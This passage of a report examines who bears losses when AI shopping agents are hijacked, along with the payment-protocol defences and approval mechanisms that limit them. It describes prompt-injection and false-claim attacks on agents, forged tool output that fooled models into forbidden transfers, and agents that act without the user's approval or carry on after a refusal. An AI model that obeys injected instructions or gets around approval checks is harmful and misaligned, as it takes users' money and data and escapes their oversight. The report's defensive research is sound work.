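The limit on the consumer's share of the loss also differs between credit and debit cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the limit at typically $50 for unauthorised credit card payments and up to $500 for debit cards, provided that the consumer gives the bank adequate notice. A user who reports a debit card theft late could therefore lose the whole $400 payment, even if everyone agrees that it was unauthorised.

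### The European Union

Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which still applies in the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. According to Better Regulation's *Article 74 Payer's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*, the payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if her means of payment was lost, stolen or misappropriated, but normally nothing if she couldn't have detected this before the payment. If the agent was tricked by white text on a white background, that would support her claim that she couldn't have. It is harder to say whether a user who asks an agent to buy ink has consented to whatever payment it then makes.

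PSD2's replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, comes closer to settling this. In the agreed text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a payment is not authorised if it was "initiated or modified by a third party" acting without the user's consent. An attacker who redirects to himself a payment meant for a marketplace has arguably modified it. The bank's best reply is that no outsider placed or changed the order, because the user's own agent placed it through the consent procedure she had agreed with the bank. The provision mentions fraudulently obtained credentials but not AI agents, so its wording allows both arguments.

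If the user denies having authorised the payment, the bank has to prove that she did, and a record that it authenticated the payment may not be enough. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the user. In that case, it has 15 business days to refund her or justify its refusal.

If she was grossly negligent, she would lose the full $400. The Council's text describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a card's code in plain view beside the card. Relevant factors can include how new and complex the fraud was, which would favour the victim of an injection, how well she protected her credentials, and whether the bank had specifically warned her. A user who gave an agent her banking password despite such a warning would be in a much weaker position.

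The regulation also provides a refund for one kind of authorised payment, where a fraudster manipulates a consumer into paying by posing as her bank through channels that appear to be the bank's. The false login request that Vissers and Van hamme placed in bunq's app resembles this, so a customer who believed such a message and sent money because of it might qualify. The ink buyer wouldn't, because the seller didn't pose as her bank. Investment and romance scams don't qualify either, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

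Another rule might help her if she paid by card. A payer can reclaim an authorised payment within eight weeks if her authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A $400 charge for printer ink would probably meet the second condition. The first condition depends on whether the authorisation was her original request, which named no amount, or the agent's click on a page that showed $400.

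European law already has a category for companies that start payments from a customer's bank account, called payment initiation service providers. Under the new text, they may not change the amount or recipient, and they must compensate the bank if they are liable for an unauthorised payment. An agent developer licensed as one of these providers would bear a clear share of the risk, but it is less clear how these duties apply to a browser agent that logs in to the bank's ordinary website as the user.

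Users can't rely on the new rules yet. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026. Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December. The Paypers calculates that the main refund rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if they are then published in early 2027.

### The United Kingdom

A British user has two possible routes to a refund. Her bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Since October 2024, a second route has covered victims of authorised push payment fraud, even though they authorised the payment themselves. *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (Payment Systems Regulator, 2023) describes this as fraud in which a fraudster "tricks someone into sending a payment" to an account outside the victim's control.

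The scheme covers transfers through Faster Payments and CHAPS, two UK systems for moving money between bank accounts, according to Lexis+'s *UK Authorised Push Payment (APP) Fraud Reimbursement Regime*. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A victim can recover up to £85,000 per claim, and Yurday writes in *APP scam reimbursement* that the bank may deduct up to £100. Victims have 13 months after the final payment to claim, according to Global Reg Hub's *Financial Crime*.

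Banks can refuse customers who took part in the fraud, and the scheme excludes civil disputes and payments for unlawful purposes. Banks can also refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but Freshfields (2024) says the regulator limited this to failures in four duties: heeding the bank's interventions, reporting promptly, answering requests for information and involving the police. FINTRAIL's *Details of new UK requirements* adds that the regulator calls gross negligence a "very high bar" and expects it to apply in few cases. Using an agent doesn't in itself breach any of the four duties.

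The attacker tricked the ink buyer's software, not her, so a bank could refuse her first claim because she had authorised the agent, and her second because nobody had deceived her. Those refusals would be hard to defend together. If the bank treats the agent's click as her consent, it should arguably treat the trick that produced the click as a trick on her. The bank could avoid that conclusion by saying the click wasn't hers, but then she never authorised the payment. The scheme's definition doesn't mention agents, and this argument remains untested.

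UK authorities have so far chosen to study the risks of AI agents. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described existing regulation as flexible and, instead of seeking legislation, asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to examine those risks.

### What the payment method changes

The payment method affects how easily anyone can get the money back from the thief. With a card, the user's bank can start a chargeback, which reclaims the money from the merchant's bank. An instant bank transfer is much harder to undo. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) notes that money that arrives in ten seconds on a Sunday can't be recalled on Monday, so fraud checks that relied on a delay no longer work. The user may still have a right to a refund, but her bank will probably have to pay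 it from its own funds, which gives the bank a reason to contest her claim.

Cryptocurrency offers the least protection. A user who holds her own wallet has no bank to claim against, so any recovery depends on the thief returning the money, as it did with the Grok wallet. EU law makes a limited exception for electronic money tokens, which are cryptocurrency tied to an official currency. The Council of the European Union's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) treats these tokens as funds, and a company that transfers them for a client may be providing a payment service. But according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, the new regulation will apply to only some payments in one type of crypto-asset. The exception doesn't cover the ether requested by the fake library site that Zscaler described, because ether isn't tied to an official currency.

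The table shows what happens to the $400 under each payment method, assuming the user wasn't grossly negligent. The last column gives the legal question her refund depends on. None of these questions has a clear answer when the agent was hijacked.

| Payment | User's loss if unauthorised | User's loss if authorised | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Up to $50 | Up to $400, less anything she recovers by disputing the purchase | Does an agent have apparent authority for a payment that an attacker chose? |
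| US debit card or bank transfer | Up to $400, but less if she reports it quickly | Up to $400, less any chargeback on a card | Is the agent a person to whom she gave access? |
| EU card or bank transfer | Up to €50, possibly nothing | Up to $400, less any chargeback on a card | Did her consent to the agent cover this payment? |
| UK card | Little or nothing | Up to $400, less any chargeback | Did her consent to the agent cover this payment? |
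| UK bank transfer | Little or nothing | Up to £100 if the fraud scheme applies, otherwise $400 | Does tricking an agent count as tricking its user? |
| Cryptocurrency from her own wallet | $400, unless the thief returns it | $400, unless the thief returns it | Authorisation matters little without a bank to claim against |

Refund rules do less for victims of small thefts. The $3 licence fee on the fake library site is below both the $50 limit in the US and the £100 that a UK bank may deduct, so a user with a valid claim could still get nothing. An attacker who took $3 from each of 100,000 users would collect $300,000, and perhaps none of those users would have a claim worth making.

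### Guarantees, contracts and insurance

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the card networks' private rules, along with mandates as evidence of what the user agreed to, will decide disputes long before courts or legislatures do. That is probably right for ordinary purchases, since most people won't go to court over $400, but the rules are still being developed. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* (2026) describes a Visa service for agent payments, launched in April 2026, as a pilot with a handful of partners. In Worldpay's survey, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and half said that fraud protection would make them trust it more.

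American Express has gone further, promising to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* Registration involves checking the agent and issuing it specific payment credentials, so an unregistered browser agent that uses a saved card wouldn't qualify. Buying the wrong cartridge sounds like an erroneous purchase. Whether a payment that an attacker caused also counts would depend on the guarantee's terms, which a user should check before relying on it.

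US officials and the payments industry have shown little interest in new laws. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that this wasn't the time for laws on AI agents, though he also warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The head of the Electronic Transactions Association, an industry group, told Congress in January that many existing principles of consent and liability apply to agents, according to the Center for Data Innovation. That may well be true, but requiring the user's consent for a payment doesn't settle whether the ink buyer gave it.

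If her bank doesn't have to pay, the user can seek compensation from the agent's developer. Goodwin considers this dispute the more serious legal risk. The outcome would depend heavily on the developer's terms of service, particularly whether they make the user responsible for everything the agent does and whether they cap the developer's liability. If a contract capped compensation at the fees paid over the past year, for example, a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of her $400, and only if she could show that the developer was at fault. Consumer law may override some terms like these.

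Insurance could help if the developer is liable but can't pay. The EU requires licensed payment initiation providers to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. According to the Council's text, these providers have had trouble buying this insurance, and the text lets them hold capital instead. If insurers already find these companies hard to cover, they may find it even harder to cover agents that attackers can hijack in large numbers at once.

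### Data losses

These refund rules return stolen money, but there is no comparable refund for stolen data. If a hijacked agent leaks the ink buyer's card number and a thief uses it, her bank may restore the amount he took. If the agent leaks her address and order history, she may be able to sue for damages, but she would first have to find out about the leak, identify who was legally responsible and put a value on the harm.

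## Do spending limits and signed payment orders contain a hijacked agent?

A spending limit can cap what a hijacked agent spends if software outside the model enforces it and the agent has no other way to pay. The limit can't ensure that the user wanted what the agent bought. Payment companies have begun to write such limits into signed orders for agents, and researchers have tested agents and their spending limits against attackers who inject instructions, lie about stock or charge twice.

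### How AP2 turns a request into a signed order

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user, merchant or wallet has authorised. The signer computes a signature from the record and a secret key, so others can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

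AP2 originally had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the chosen items and a payment mandate for the money. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, has a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Each mandate is open while it contains only the user's conditions, and closed once it covers a particular cart. Researchers still use the older names, and the table shows roughly how they correspond to the new ones.

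| Original mandate | Version 0.2 | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Open checkout and payment mandates | The user | Merchant, wallet and payment network |
| Cart | Closed checkout mandate, containing the merchant's signed cart | The merchant signs the cart; the user signs the mandate, or the agent does if she is away | Merchant |
| Payment | Closed payment mandate | The user, or the agent if she is away | Wallet, payment network and the merchant's payment processor |

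Suppose the ink buyer wants her agent to order a cartridge while she is out. The purchase would go through these steps:

1. The agent drafts her conditions, such as one black cartridge from the marketplace for at most $30.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, called a trusted surface, shows her the conditions. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandates for her. They name the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
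3. The agent shops alone and fills a cart. The merchant signs the cart, which fixes its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the signed cart, so nobody can use the payment for a different one.
5. Her wallet checks the payment against her conditions. If it meets all of them, the wallet releases a token that can pay for this cart only.
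6. The merchant checks the cart against her conditions and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token and the cart match.

If the user is present, she sees the finished cart and signs the closed mandates herself, so she doesn't need to set conditions in advance.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bans language models from the trusted surface and requires every check to run in deterministic code, so even a persuasive product description can't get a $31 payment past a $30 limit. In one variant, the company that provides the agent holds the signing key and signs for the user after she agrees. That company must keep the key from the agent, because a hijacked agent with the key could write its own permissions.

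### What the conditions bound

AP2's documentation calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If an injection leads the agent to a malicious product, the conditions should keep the worst-case impact "strictly bounded".

Let $C$ be the set of conditions in the open mandates and $p$ a proposed purchase. Each condition $c$ gives 1 if $p$ meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The purchase is valid if

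$$V(p) = \prod_{c \in C} c(p) = 1.$$

If any condition fails, the whole check fails. Conditions can restrict the amount, the payee, the items, the date, and the card or account. For repeated purchases, a budget condition adds up earlier payments and caps the total. A checker has to treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed.

These conditions would have stopped the payment to a stranger in the printer example. The stranger isn't an allowed payee, so the wallet would withhold the token. A charge of $400 would also fail the $30 condition.

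But if $C$ is empty, the product has no factors and equals 1 for every purchase. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found this in one of the two sample shopping agents that Google publishes with AP2. That sample, for purchases with the user present, creates mandates without conditions. AP2's own tests confirm that an empty list of conditions produces no violations. This is partly by design, since the user is supposed to check the finished cart. But her attention is then the only limit on what the agent buys, and a developer who builds on the sample may not notice. The other sample, for purchases while the user is away, does restrict the payee and the amount.

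A hijacked agent might also use one mandate to pay for several carts at the same time. AP2 forbids agents from doing this, but a hijacked agent may ignore the rule. AP2 suggests having ordinary software guard the agent's signing key. It also allows wallets and payment networks to reject overlapping orders, but doesn't require them to. If nothing blocks the overlapping orders, five carts at $30 each could cost the ink buyer $150.

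Mandates can't limit payments that don't use them, either. In the printer example, the agent entered a saved card number in a web form, where nobody checks a mandate. AP2 contains an agent's spending only if the agent can't pay any other way.

### Related schemes and what the signatures prove

Other companies' schemes cover different parts of the problem. Louck and colleagues describe Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as after-the-fact proof of what the user authorised, which can help settle a dispute but can't prevent a payment. Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for individual web requests, usually in cryptocurrency, and one of AP2's samples uses it for payment. Visa's service for agent payments was still a pilot when Worldpay described it.

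AP2's mandates are also meant as evidence. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that AP2 works with, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business" and the payment mandate as proof that "protects funds". A merchant can use the checkout mandate to show that the user authorised a cart. This could hurt a user whose agent relied on a false listing. Her bank could cite the valid signature as proof that she authorised the payment, and the signed cart would not show that the listing was false.

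### Instructions in product descriptions

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published the first known prompt injection attacks on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

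In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' stored details and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The ranking result is clearer, but Debi and colleagues used a single shopping request and measured which product ranked first, not which one the user paid for.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2026, using AP2's sample agent for purchases made with the user present. They assumed an honest user and a malicious seller who could write anything in a product description. They call their attacks Vault Whisper, Branded Whisper and Selection Whisper.

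In a Vault Whisper, the seller's text includes an instruction for the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. The attack worked in 90% of 50 trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model. The wallet returned the payment methods for whatever email address the agent put in its request. This is another confused deputy problem, like the one with Hardy's compiler. The agent received a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242" rather than a full card number, so the attack leaks private data but doesn't move money by itself. AP2's conditions can't stop the attack, because the lookup happens before there is a cart or a payment to check. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to fix it.

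In a Branded Whisper, the text contains an instruction to alter the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or paying a different merchant. This worked in 56% of 50 trials on the same model, and the altered carts still had valid signatures. In a Selection Whisper, the text contains a false claim about the products but no instruction. This worked in 73.3% of 90 trials on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the default model's successor, but in only 23.3% on the default model.

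Louck and colleagues got their two highest success rates for attacks that give instructions after revising the wording. With the model unchanged, Vault Whisper succeeded 32% of the time in the first round, 60% in the second and 90% in the third, while Branded Whisper rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. As in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker who could revise the text did much better than the first attempt suggested. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper model lines, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general.

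### Why a false claim leaves a valid cart

Suppose a seller offers one cartridge at $18 and another at $27. The seller adds a sentence claiming that the cheaper one has been discontinued and replaced by the other. The agent acts on this claim and puts the $27 cartridge in the cart, so the buyer pays $9 more.

The purchase passes every check. The cartridge exists, its price matches the listing, the payment goes to the seller who displayed it, and the total is below the buyer's $30 limit. The seller's signature on the cart is genuine. The false sentence was in the product description, and the signed cart records what the agent chose but not why. If the buyer sees the cart before approving it, the agent may well repeat the false claim as its reason for choosing the cartridge.

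Selection Whisper deceives the agent rather than injecting instructions, so solving prompt injection wouldn't stop it. The agent would still have to read sellers' descriptions, and it couldn't dismiss every claim that a product is discontinued, because some are true.

Louck and colleagues found some evidence that models that resist instructions can still accept false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but accepted a false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is approximate. The Selection Whisper attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and Google's more expensive Pro models were no safer than some of the cheaper ones.

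They also tried the strongest sentence on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected it in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. A page without the sentence never had this effect. The samples are small, but the difference is large. The assistant only recommended products and didn't buy them. A filter on what users type does little to protect an agent that gets its information from sellers.

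Some models do much better, and Claude Opus 5 gave in only 1.2% of the time. When it resisted, it asked the merchant about availability, suggested a third product, or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Models can evidently learn to check a seller's claims, although asking the merchant won't help if the merchant is lying. A user can't easily tell which models do this. Louck and colleagues found no reliable link between resistance and price, maker or general ability.

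### What A-VIP blocks and what it can only flag

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which compares each step towards payment with what the user authorised. It doesn't need to judge whether a product description is malicious.

A-VIP counters Vault Whisper by stopping the agent from choosing whose payment methods to look up. The agent gets a single-use token tied to the logged-in user, the cart and one merchant, and never handles the user's account identifier. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the wallet would also stop the lookup. They prefer the token because another merchant can't reuse it and because providers wouldn't each have to write their own check.

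A-VIP defends against Branded Whisper by recording each listing's product, price and currency when the agent sees it. It rejects a cart if an item or price doesn't match the record, the quantity exceeds the request, the total is wrong, or the payment goes to someone other than the merchant who displayed the product. These checks use only arithmetic and comparisons, so rewording the attack doesn't help. In the tests, they blocked every kind of cart tampering without rejecting any legitimate carts.

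A Selection Whisper leaves no mismatch to detect, so the same checks rejected none of the 68 carts produced by successful attacks. A-VIP therefore adds a price rule. If the user hasn't set a budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest matching product, the software asks her to confirm. The rule flagged all 68 carts, but it was bound to, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. It would miss a bad product that was the cheapest match, such as the half-price ink that never ships.

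The rule also flags purchases that the user wants. Of 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it interrupted all 16 without a stated budget and none of the eight with one. Louck and colleagues recommend setting a budget to avoid these interruptions and write that this leaves the protection intact, which is hard to reconcile with their own rule. If a $30 budget counts as permission to spend up to $30, the rule would not flag the $27 cartridge.

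They also checked what AP2's own conditions would have stopped, by applying the payee and amount conditions from the sample agent for absent users to the results of attacks on 27 models. The attacks used false claims rather than instructions, such as that a price had risen or that an extra item was compulsory. The table compares the results with A-VIP's design.

| What the seller's text causes | AP2's payee and amount conditions | A-VIP |
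|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker | Blocked all 634 cases | Blocks |
| A price above the displayed one | Blocked all 534 cases when the limit equalled the displayed price | Blocks |
| An extra item with no change in the total | Allowed all 597 cases | Blocks |
| A more expensive product | Blocked all 567 cases with a tight limit, but a generous limit would allow them | Flags if the user set no budget |
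| A lookup of another customer's payment methods | Can't check, because there is no mandate yet | Blocks |

Conditions that AP2 already supports would therefore have stopped every redirected payment, the outcome that could cost the user most. The researchers didn't run these attacks live against the sample agent for absent users, so the counts show how many finished carts the conditions would accept or reject, not how often that agent would be fooled. A-VIP's results come from its own designers, who also built the benchmark.

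### Limits stated to a model and limits enforced on it

A user or developer can write "pay only these three recipients" in a model's instructions, or program the payment software to refuse payments to anyone else. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares the two methods using attacks from a public contest that opened in March 2026. Participants competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk an agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

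The contest had five policy levels. Level 1 allowed payments of up to $50,000 to anyone. Level 2 allowed payments of up to $2,500 to three approved recipients, and level 3 allowed up to $500 to one. Level 4 allowed up to $1,000 to one approved recipient, but each payment needed an audit code. Level 5 allowed no payments.

Each attack ran in two set-ups. In one, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested, so the policy held only if the model followed it. In the other, a separate program checked each transfer against the policy before the bank acted. At levels 2 to 4, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the separate check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and the agent still made a permitted payment in 25,370 of them. The check refused 187 transfers, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't approved.

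A check that refuses all recipients not on a list should block all payments to them, so the zero mainly shows that the program worked and that nobody found a way around it. The 140 failures, about 0.2% of runs, are more informative. People had written the attacks against the contest's agent and Uchibeke replayed them unchanged, so an attacker who adapted to each of the 14 models would probably do better. One contest session accounted for 67 of the failures, so one person with a good idea had a large effect on the rate.

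The most successful attack added text to a message that imitated the output of the bank's recipient-checking tool and appeared to approve the payee. In runs that replayed the whole conversation, this led to 111 forbidden payments across seven of the 14 models, apparently because the models treated the forged text as a real check. The separate program, which never read the conversation, looked up the actual recipient, found that it wasn't on the list, and refused the payment.

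In Level 5, an even plainer example, the instructions told the model to attempt transfers and said a guard would intercept them. Without a guard, 5,362 of 22,320 runs ended in a payment, but when there was one, the bank refused all 9,385 transfers the models requested. These results don't measure how easily attackers can fool a model, because the instructions told it to attempt the transfers, but they show that a model's restraint matters little when it has no power to pay.

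Developers still seem to need the check, even if they choose one of the five models, out of 14, that made no forbidden payments at levels 2 to 4. Uchibeke argues that a small contest doesn't reveal the worst an attacker could do, and most of the models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test lifted their users' spending caps.

An approved-recipient list won't stop an attacker who can profit from payments to someone on it. An approved marketplace, for example, may have thousands of sellers, and the attacker could be one of them. At level 4, the models requested a transfer in 79.4% of runs without the check, almost always to the approved recipient. Uchibeke counts neither the requests nor the payments as failures, because the policy allowed them. But he warns that a payment to an approved recipient isn't necessarily legitimate, since every run began with someone trying to manipulate the agent.

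Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and he designed, ran and analysed the test himself. He has released the data and scoring code, and he counted completed transfers instead of relying on judgement, which makes the main result easier to trust. The test had no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would block a payment that someone needed. The attackers also wrote to the agent directly, which gave them more control than a seller would have if they could only edit a product page.

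### Staying within budget while buying badly

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tests whether agents spend money well. Its results, published in November 2026, cover 12 models on 80 payment tasks. In each task, an agent had a small budget to buy data from simulated sellers, answer a question with it, and report its expenses. The agent paid through x402 in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Some sellers charged more than their listed price, asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, or delivered the wrong data.

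Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Other models did far worse, particularly on the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model from the same company, passed two. Across all 12 models, agents accepted 60 of the 343 prices that were above the listed price. They also paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a repeat payment.

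None of these tricks requires a prompt injection, since a seller only has to send another bill. An agent that can keep to a budget may still fall for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could buy what it needed within a budget, but only seven of the 26 with dishonest sellers. It received nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and paid them all. Claude Opus 5.5 also received nine such requests and refused them all.

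In one task, Sonnet and Opus each had a budget of $0.024 and had spent $0.012 when a seller asked for a repeat payment of $0.001. Sonnet paid it and finished at $0.013. Opus refused, bought the same data from another seller for $0.010, and finished at $0.022. Both stayed within the budget, but Chen and colleagues failed Sonnet's run for the duplicate payment. A user who cared only about the total might have preferred Sonnet's run, but she would probably object to an agent that pays any bill it receives once the bills are larger.

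The results are more useful for comparing models than for determining exactly how reliable each one is. Each model attempted each task only once. A score of 79 out of 80 is consistent with a true pass rate as low as 93%, and 26 out of 26 with one as low as 87%. The budgets were tiny, and agents might behave differently with $500. All three researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service that gave the agents access to their models and probably benefits if more people let agents pay for things.

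Chen and colleagues recommend basing an agent's spending authority on its model's measured performance and having the agent check receipts and listed prices before paying. Ordinary software could do both checks by keeping receipts to detect a second charge for the same file and comparing each bill with the listed price. Neither check would show whether the file was worth buying.

### What a limit leaves the agent to choose

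A limit divides all possible purchases into those it allows and those it blocks. Let $F$ be the purchases that meet the user's conditions and $U$ the ones she would be happy with. Enforcement keeps the agent inside $F$, and a cumulative budget of $M$ keeps the total at or below $M$. But a hijacked or deceived agent can still choose anything in

$$F \setminus U,$$

the purchases that her conditions allow but she wouldn't want. If the ink buyer allows any black cartridge from the marketplace for up to $30, this set includes cartridges for other printers, overpriced copies, and listings from sellers who never ship. She can lose $30 on any of them without the agent breaking a rule.

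She can shrink the set by adding conditions. AP2 lets her list the approved merchants and the acceptable product numbers, which would exclude cartridges for other printers. If she names the exact cartridge, seller and price, very little can go wrong unless the seller fails to deliver. But then she has already compared the offers herself, and the agent only has to place the order. That may be enough for a cartridge she buys every few months. It's of little use when she wants the agent to find out which printer to buy, because she can't list the right products until it has done the research, which requires reading what sellers write.

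## Does asking the user to approve each payment or message help?

A user who can't specify the right purchase in advance can still review each one before it goes through. This works fairly well for payments if she sees the real payee and amount, answers where the agent can't interfere, and gets few enough requests that she still reads them. Approval protects private data much less, because a leak may never trigger an approval request.

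### What an approval has to do

Suppose a malicious listing has hijacked the ink buyer's agent, which is about to pay $400 to a stranger. If the agent writes the approval request, it can ask her to confirm an $18 cartridge. The software that carries out the action, not the model, therefore has to show her the payee, the amount and any data that will be sent. That software also has to refuse anything that differs from what she approved, or the agent could get her approval for one payment and make another.

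For approval to help, the user's answer has to travel through a channel the agent doesn't control. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that approval gates fail when the agent can reach the approval channel. The user also has to read the request, which no software can guarantee.

Some products act without asking the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or refuse its actions in that browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. Under a setting called "Needs approval", Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting would expect to be asked. These products change often,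 so the details may already be out of date.

### Dynamic linking

European payment law already requires part of this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves who she is in at least two ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. Because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the European Commission added a requirement called dynamic linking:

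1. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. She authenticates, which generates a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for a payment with the same amount and payee, and only once.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The law leaves the technique open, as the EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed. One way to do it is for the bank to compute the code from the payment details with a secret key $k$:

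$$c = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{amount},\ \text{payee},\ r).$$

Here MAC is a function whose output nobody can compute without the key, and $r$ is a number the bank uses only once. If a hijacked agent changes a payment from $18 to $400 after the user approves it, the bank computes a different code and rejects the payment.

Dynamic linking ensures that the payment the user approved is the one the bank makes. It also partly protects the channel used for approval. Banks have to protect the information they display from tampering. If the user approves payments on a phone or computer that has other uses, banks also have to limit the damage if someone takes over that device. An agent in the user's laptop browser can't change what the bank's app shows on the user's phone, but the user loses much of that benefit if the agent can operate the phone too.

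The payee's name may still mislead her. Euro-area banks have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers since October 2025, and The Paypers expects the EU's new rules to extend it to all credit transfers in mid-2029. The check helps against a thief who uses a false name, but not against one who opens an account under a plausible company name. Approving the amount and payee also doesn't tell her whether the seller will ship the ink, or whether the cheaper cartridge had really sold out.

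Banks may also skip authentication for some payments, such as those to payees on a list the user has approved, repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments the bank rates as low risk. They may skip it for payments of up to €30 too, until the payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number. The $3 fee on the fake library site would fall under the €30 limit, and the ink might too. These exemptions are sensible for people, who would otherwise have to authenticate constantly, but they mean that a small theft by an agent may never trigger a prompt on the user's phone.

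### Do people read the requests?

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask users for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, a much higher rate than for commands.

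A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may still be careful, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who believed they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

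The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces approval requests. People probably take more care with their own bank accounts. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout, although the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 requests.

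Let $s$ be the chance that a hijacked agent requests a harmful action, and $c$ the share of such requests that the user catches. The harmful action then goes ahead with probability

$$s(1 - c).$$

With $s = 1\%$, a user who catches 13.6% lowers the risk to 0.86%, one who catches 5% lowers it to 0.95%, and a careful user who catches 90% lowers it to 0.1%. An approval step that people click through therefore barely lowers the risk, but it does create a record that the user agreed.

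Fatigue also leads people to turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents damage.

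Handing over a task may make people less suspicious. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that a person who delegates to an agent starts asking whether the task is done instead of whether it is safe. Refusing a request may also not stop the agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued with another approach.

The evidence on how people use good information is more encouraging. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

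| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

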